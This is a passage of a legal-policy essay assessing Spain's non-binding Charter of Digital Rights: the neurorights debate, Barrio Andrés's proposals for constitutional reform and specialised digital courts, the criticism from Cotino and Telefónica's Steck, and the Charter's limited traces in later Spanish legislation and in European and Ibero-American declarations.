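New rights could also weaken protection. Freedom of thought is absolute in international law, so a state may not restrict it even in an emergency. Rollnert-Liern (2026), in *Reconfigurando la libertad de pensamiento ante el impacto de las neurotecnologías*, reports the objection that a new right to cognitive liberty could probably be balanced against public safety. He also shows that freedom of thought protects against more than physical force. In *Kang v Republic of Korea* (2003), the UN Human Rights Committee found it coercive to offer a prisoner better treatment and a better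 chance of parole in order to change his political opinions.

Andorno disagrees because he thinks the ban on coercion covers only religion and belief, and only force or criminal penalties, so it may not apply to neurotechnology. Rollnert-Liern proposes keeping freedom of thought absolute in name but treating it as a presumption against interference that a state can rebut. The old right would then also allow exceptions, which would reduce its advantage over a new one.

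### León, UNESCO and Cantabria

EU member states issued the León Declaration on European neurotechnology on 24 October 2023. Barrio Andrés cites it in support of new rights, but in the commitment he quotes, the states promised expert debates on how far existing rules, and those about to be adopted, protect people's rights. Assessing those rules is the first step in Velasco Caballero's method, and it leaves open whether any new right is necessary.

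Barrio Andrés's article sets out several options that UNESCO's bioethics committee suggested in December 2021, including additions to human rights treaties and a new universal declaration on neurotechnology. On 11 November 2025 UNESCO's General Conference instead adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which does not bind states as a treaty would. According to Rollnert-Liern, it is one of several recent international documents that favour a broad interpretation of existing rights. The Recommendation's broad idea of coercion includes social pressure and the perception of disadvantage, so it might cover an employee who wears a concentration headset for fear of falling behind colleagues.

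Some of those who first proposed neurorights have also lowered their expectations. Rollnert-Liern names the Neurorights Foundation, which grew out of Yuste's work, and Andorno, who the Universidad de Valencia's *La UNESCO ante la ética de las neurotecnologías* (2026) mentions was a member of UNESCO's expert group. Barrio Andrés called for a treaty and constitutional reform at about the time these proponents were turning to the interpretation of existing rights.

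In December 2024 the Partido Popular, Spain's main opposition party, registered a work plan for a Senate study panel on AI that would also examine neurorights and "neurosurveillance". Such a panel can recommend laws but not pass them. Senator Javier Márquez said that nobody should know what another person thinks.

Rollnert-Liern mentions two Spanish texts that have taken up neurorights: the Charter and a digital health law in the northern region of Cantabria, which he still described as a draft in 2026. Article 29 of the draft, on "neurorights and neurodata", would limit the use of neurotechnology in healthcare in the same terms as the Charter. These terms are hard to turn into rules because section XXVI gives aims for a law but no actual limits. The draft also would not cover headsets for leisure or work. In its preamble, the regional government calls the word "neurorights" symbolic and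 says that such rights derive from existing fundamental rights and are not a new legal category.

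## What a non-binding charter can achieve

Barrio Andrés said in December 2021 that the Charter's lack of legal force had caused "understandable disappointment", but he listed several things that such a text could still do. He has also argued that a right is worth little until someone can enforce it. The two positions are consistent if the Charter is a step towards binding law, in which case its value depends largely on what legislators and courts do with it.

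### Five uses, and a preference for constitutional reform

Barrio Andrés's most ambitious use for the Charter is as a model for legislation. In May 2021 he hoped that it would lead to legal and even constitutional reforms, and perhaps to a binding charter of digital rights. In his December lecture he proposed, more specifically, an organic law that would update and expand digital rights.

The other four uses need no new statute. Public authorities could encourage companies to adopt codes of conduct based on the Charter's principles. Ministries could draw on it when making digital policy, a use he added in December. Judges and officials could consult it when existing law contains a vague concept. The Charter could also start a debate on rights that no law yet recognises, for instance in neurotechnology.

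Barrio Andrés wrote in May that earlier charters of digital rights had influenced public debate and been taken up in declarations by parliaments and international organisations. They had not led to legislation, he added, with exceptions such as Title X of Organic Law 3/2018.

Barrio Andrés would still prefer to amend the constitution, and he discusses three obstacles that the expert group had analysed. One is the procedure for changing the part of the constitution that contains article 18. Two thirds of each house must first approve the reform in principle. After an election, two thirds of each new house must approve the text, and voters must then accept it in a referendum.

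Another obstacle is that anyone who proposes a new fundamental right has to identify its essential content, meaning the powers without which the right would exist only in name. A right to have a search engine remove outdated links passes this test, because it is clear who may ask for what, and from whom. The right to truth that Barrio Andrés would like as a defence against fake news is much harder to define, and he doesn't explain who would decide what is true or what a reader could demand. Agreement on such a right would also be hard to reach. Cotino Hueso, for example, in a chapter heading in his book on the Charter, calls it fortunate that section XV, on truthful information, doesn't address disinformation.

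The last obstacle is EU law. Spanish courts must interpret the constitution in light of EU law when they apply that law, so Spain would also need the EU institutions' support for a national charter to have full effect.

An organic law avoids the worst of these difficulties because it needs neither an election nor a referendum. Barrio Andrés notes that many supposedly new rights already have a basis in the 1978 constitution, chiefly in article 18.4, and that parliament or the courts could develop them. The coordinator of the expert group, Tomás de la Quadra-Salcedo, was more sceptical about new rights. In a student thesis, *La carta española de derechos digitales*, Moyano Herruzo contrasts the two men and quotes De la Quadra-Salcedo's view that technology creates new areas of conflict rather than new rights.

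### Remedies, from codes of conduct to a digital court

Barrio Andrés uses familiar rights to explain why declaring a right is not enough. The constitution protects life, but that protection would have no practical effect if the criminal code did not punish homicide. Personal liberty depends in the same way on habeas corpus, the procedure for bringing a detained person before a judge. He adopts the Italian legal philosopher Luigi Ferrajoli's idea that a constitutional democracy is legitimate to the extent that its guarantees work. He concludes that a state may damage its legitimacy if it recognises new rights without guarantees.

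The Charter's last two sections contain little that Barrio Andrés would count as a guarantee. Section XXVII creates no new remedies and offers only "appropriate incentives" for self-regulation. Section XXVIII is a single sentence in which the Spanish government promises action only on provisions "within its powers". The government set no deadline and assigned nobody to check progress.

Barrio Andrés's own proposals go much further. According to the table of contents of Cotino's book, his 2022 chapter on section XXVII begins with regulated self-regulation, in which an industry writes its own rules within legal limits and under public supervision. Under the GDPR, for example, a trade association can already draft a code of conduct and submit it to the data protection authority for approval. The chapter then covers out-of-court protection by administrative bodies that act somewhat like courts.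 The Transparency Council, which heard Civio's first complaint about BOSCO, the electricity discount program, is roughly such a body. The rest of the chapter covers reforms to procedural law, a specialised court and a separate branch of the judiciary.

In the May 2021 article, he prefers the judicial options because the constitution guarantees everyone access to a court, and only courts can settle a dispute with a final decision that the state can enforce.

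Barrio Andrés first suggests a single national court, modelled on the Audiencia Nacional, to hear digital cases in private and criminal law, both at first instance and on appeal. He argues that these cases are complex and need specialists, that many cross regional boundaries, and that Spain could not afford to equip every judicial district. His precedent is the review of decisions by the Spanish Data Protection Agency. He found the results sometimes inconsistent when regional high courts did this work, but a uniform and useful body of case law developed after it moved to the Audiencia Nacional.

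The Audiencia Nacional ruled against Civio in the BOSCO case before the Supreme Court reversed the outcome, which is a reason for caution about that precedent. A central court can make rulings more consistent without making them more favourable to people's digital rights. The court Barrio Andrés describes would not have heard the case anyway, because Civio was suing a ministry under administrative law.

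His alternative is a digital court in every judicial district. He compares it to the courts for violence against women, which parliament created in 2004 and which have both criminal and civil powers. Such a court might let someone have a harasser prosecuted and claim compensation in the same court. Putting one in every district would also be expensive, and cost is one of his arguments for a central court.

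In the longer term, Barrio Andrés would add a fifth branch to Spain's civil, criminal, administrative and labour courts. It would deal with digital rights, digital goods and services, data protection, domain names, cybercrime and cybersecurity. Parliament would have to decide whether to include digital rights at work. He points out that the present division is not fixed, since labour cases once belonged to civil law and other countries have separate branches for tax, family or mining disputes.

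A fifth branch would be hard to delimit, because so many contracts and crimes now involve a digital service. Barrio Andrés suggests basing a definition on the EU's 2019 directive on contracts for digital content and services. That directive covers sales to consumers, so it would not help a judge classify an online fraud or a dispute over a public authority's algorithm. He calls the idea of a fifth branch extremely ambitious and would wait until digital law has matured.

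There is no sign that Spain has adopted any of the three court proposals.

### Cotino's criticism, Steck's reply and the Portuguese law

Cotino Hueso bases his complaint that the drafters were too timid on specific omissions. For example, he considers the 2018 rules on correcting false information online especially deficient, and he writes in a heading of his chapter on expression that the Charter does not improve them. In another heading he calls for a reference to judicial guarantees or independent authorities, and Barrio Andrés holds a similar view on that point.

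Barrio Andrés's criticism that most of the Charter restates existing law is a bigger problem for its use as a legislative model than its lack of legal force. If he is right, a legislator who copies it will change very little. There are exceptions, such as the right in section XVIII to an explanation of public decisions in plain language.

Christoph Steck, Telefónica's director of public policy and internet, sees the Charter's lack of binding force as a strength. Telefónica's *Challenges and opportunities of Spain's Digital Rights Charter* reports what he said in a debate with Barrio Andrés at a law school in Madrid. Steck argued that technology changes faster than institutions can legislate, so detailed rules soon become obsolete. He wanted flexible principles that authorities can update quickly. His examples were the EU's delegated acts and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new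 products under a regulator's supervision.

Both examples count against his conclusion because they show that binding law can be flexible. A delegated act is a binding rule that the European Commission adopts under powers granted by EU legislation, and a sandbox operates within a legal framework. The examples therefore support better legislation rather than a text without legal force. Telefónica also has an interest in the question, as one of the companies that enforceable digital rights would regulate.

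Portugal enacted its Charter of Human Rights in the Digital Era as Law 27/2021 of 17 May, two months before the Spanish Charter. Cotino thinks the Spanish text has more depth, but he points out that the Portuguese one is a law, so Portuguese courts can apply it.

That advantage is limited. Spain had its own binding list of digital rights in Title X, and both Barrio Andrés and Cotino found that many of its articles added little in practice. A right needs a statute to be enforceable, but someone must also have the power and means to enforce it.

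### What legislators have taken from the Charter

In his December 2021 lecture, Barrio Andrés gave one example of the Charter influencing legislation, a bill on the digital efficiency of the justice system. The cabinet had approved a first draft that October, and esmartcity.es (2021) described the draft as "in line with" the Charter. Barrio Andrés quoted the bill's preamble, in which the government wrote that the principles and rights of the "recently adopted" Charter had guided the bill's list of digital rights and duties.

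That bill lapsed when the prime minister called an early election in 2023. The government revived it that December as part of Royal Decree-law 6/2023, which had the force of law immediately but needed validation by the lower house. According to esmartcity.es (2024), the house validated the decree-law in January 2024 and agreed to process it as a bill too.

The preamble published in the official gazette, Boletín Oficial del Estado (2023), still contains the sentence that Barrio Andrés had quoted. The government still called the Charter "recently adopted" almost two and a half years after its adoption, evidently because it had carried the wording over from the earlier bill.

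The preamble credits the Charter only as a guide to Title I of the decree-law's first book, which covers digital rights and duties in dealings with the courts. Much of that title updates rights from a 2011 law. The government also cited a 2002 charter of citizens' rights, which already included communication with the courts by email and videoconference. The main additions are a personal online service for following one's own cases and a right for lawyers to court software that lets them disconnect from work. Either could have come from sources other than the Charter. Employees, for example, had had a right to disconnect since 2018. The government explained the timing by saying that it needed the reforms to obtain a payment from the EU's recovery fund.

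Another part of the decree-law is closer in substance to the Charter. It allows software to draft all or part of a ruling, but the judge keeps full control of the text, and the draft has no effect until the judge acts on it. This partly fulfils section XXVII.2, in which the government promised to promote AI-related rights in the justice system. However, the government did not link these rules to the Charter in the preamble, and the wish to keep judges in charge of their own rulings is enough to explain why the rules were adopted.

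The decree-law also reformed procedural law, one of the remedies in Barrio Andrés's 2022 chapter. But these reforms mostly change how courts handle all cases, through electronic files, remote hearings and faster procedures, so they don't especially help people suing a social network.

In July 2022, Parliament cited the Charter in Article 23 of Law 15/2022, on equal treatment, alongside the national AI strategy and European initiatives. Within that framework, public authorities are to favour mechanisms that take account of bias, transparency and accountability in the algorithms they use for decisions, where technically feasible. Section XVIII of the Charter covers a similar subject. The statutory duty is weak, though, and gives the person affected nothing to claim. Because the article cites several sources together, it is also impossible to tell how much the Charter contributed.

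The Supreme Court later quoted the article in the BOSCO judgment, which gave the Charter a small and indirect place in an important ruling.

Some of the Charter's supporters see a much larger influence. In a September 2025 talk published by Telos (2025), a speaker who had helped design the Charter said it had been the foundation for specific laws on employment and algorithmic transparency, but named none of them. The transparency claim may refer to Article 23. The employment claim is harder to accept, because the duty to inform workers' representatives about algorithms, which the government introduced in May 2021, and the remote working law are both older than the Charter. The public draft of November 2020 came before both and may have had some influence, but the speaker gave no evidence of it.

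Parliament does not appear to have passed the general organic law that Barrio Andrés proposed. The *Telos* talk does not mention one. A law based on the Charter would probably have covered neurorights, but Rollnert-Liern's 2026 article names only the Charter and the Cantabrian draft as Spanish texts on that subject.

### Judges, companies and the debate on new rights

Barrio Andrés's hope that judges would use the Charter to interpret vague laws has some basis in Spanish law. He cites article 3.1 of the Civil Code, under which judges, when they apply a rule, must take account of the social reality of the time. They could treat the Charter as evidence of that reality. He also cites article 10.2 of the constitution, which requires judges to interpret fundamental rights in line with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the treaties that Spain has ratified. That article does not cover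 the Charter, which is not a treaty. Judges may therefore consult the Charter but have no duty to, and those in the BOSCO case relied on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights instead.

The legal philosopher Barranco Avilés (2025), in *La Carta española de Derechos Digitales y los derechos humanos*, similarly reads the Charter as a reminder that rights are binding online and as a frame for interpreting them there. Her subject, children's rights, shows how much depends on binding texts. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child holds that under article 3 of the Convention on the Rights of the Child, a child's right to have their best interests considered applies directly and people can invoke it in court. Section X of the Charter requires schools and online services to protect the same interests, but only because "applicable legislation" already obliges them to.

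There is less to report on codes of conduct. Steck presented Telefónica's principles on artificial intelligence as an example of responsible self-regulation, but he did not attribute them to the Charter. By his account, Telefónica was among those calling for a charter of digital rights as early as 2017. In this case ideas seem to have passed from a company to the government, the opposite of the direction Barrio Andrés envisaged.

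The Charter has had a clearer effect on public policy, at least in research. The state has paid for work to develop it, including the project behind Velasco Caballero's survey of neurotechnology law, which a legislator could use.

The Charter has also kept the debate on new rights going, though mainly among specialists. In September 2024 the president of the Council of State opened a round table in Madrid at which Barrio Andrés spoke with a constitutional lawyer and a former Constitutional Court judge. The programme, *Derechos digitales y constitucionalismo digital* (Centro de Estudios Políticos y Constitucionales, 2024), described charters of this kind as non-binding declarations that suggest new solutions for fundamental rights. The Charter gave Spanish lawyers an official text to discuss in the argument over neurorights, which had begun with the proposals of 2017.

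### The European and Ibero-American declarations

In *Los derechos digitales y su regulación en España, la Unión Europea e Iberoamérica* (2023), Barrio Andrés discusses the Charter together with two later texts, the European Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles and the Ibero-American Charter of Principles and Rights in Digital Environments. According to the publisher's description, all three guide future bills, encourage public policy and provide a framework for interpretation. He had claimed largely the same uses for the Spanish Charter alone in 2021.

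Governments formalised the Ibero-American charter in March 2023, after talks that began in 2021. The speaker in *Telos* said that it extends the Spanish approach to Latin America and adds topics such as connectivity and sustainability. Spanish influence on that charter is plausible, since Spain took part and had a finished text to offer. Spanish influence on the European declaration is harder to establish. Cotino found the Commission's proposal for the declaration much less developed than the Spanish Charter, so the EU institutions evidently did not adopt the Spanish text in full.

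Neither document gives people a new right to sue, so the spread of such declarations does not solve the problem of guaranteeing the rights they list. According to the publisher's description, new European digital law has increased the compliance burden on companies and institutions. That burden comes from regulations such as the GDPR and the AI Act, which authorities can enforce with fines.
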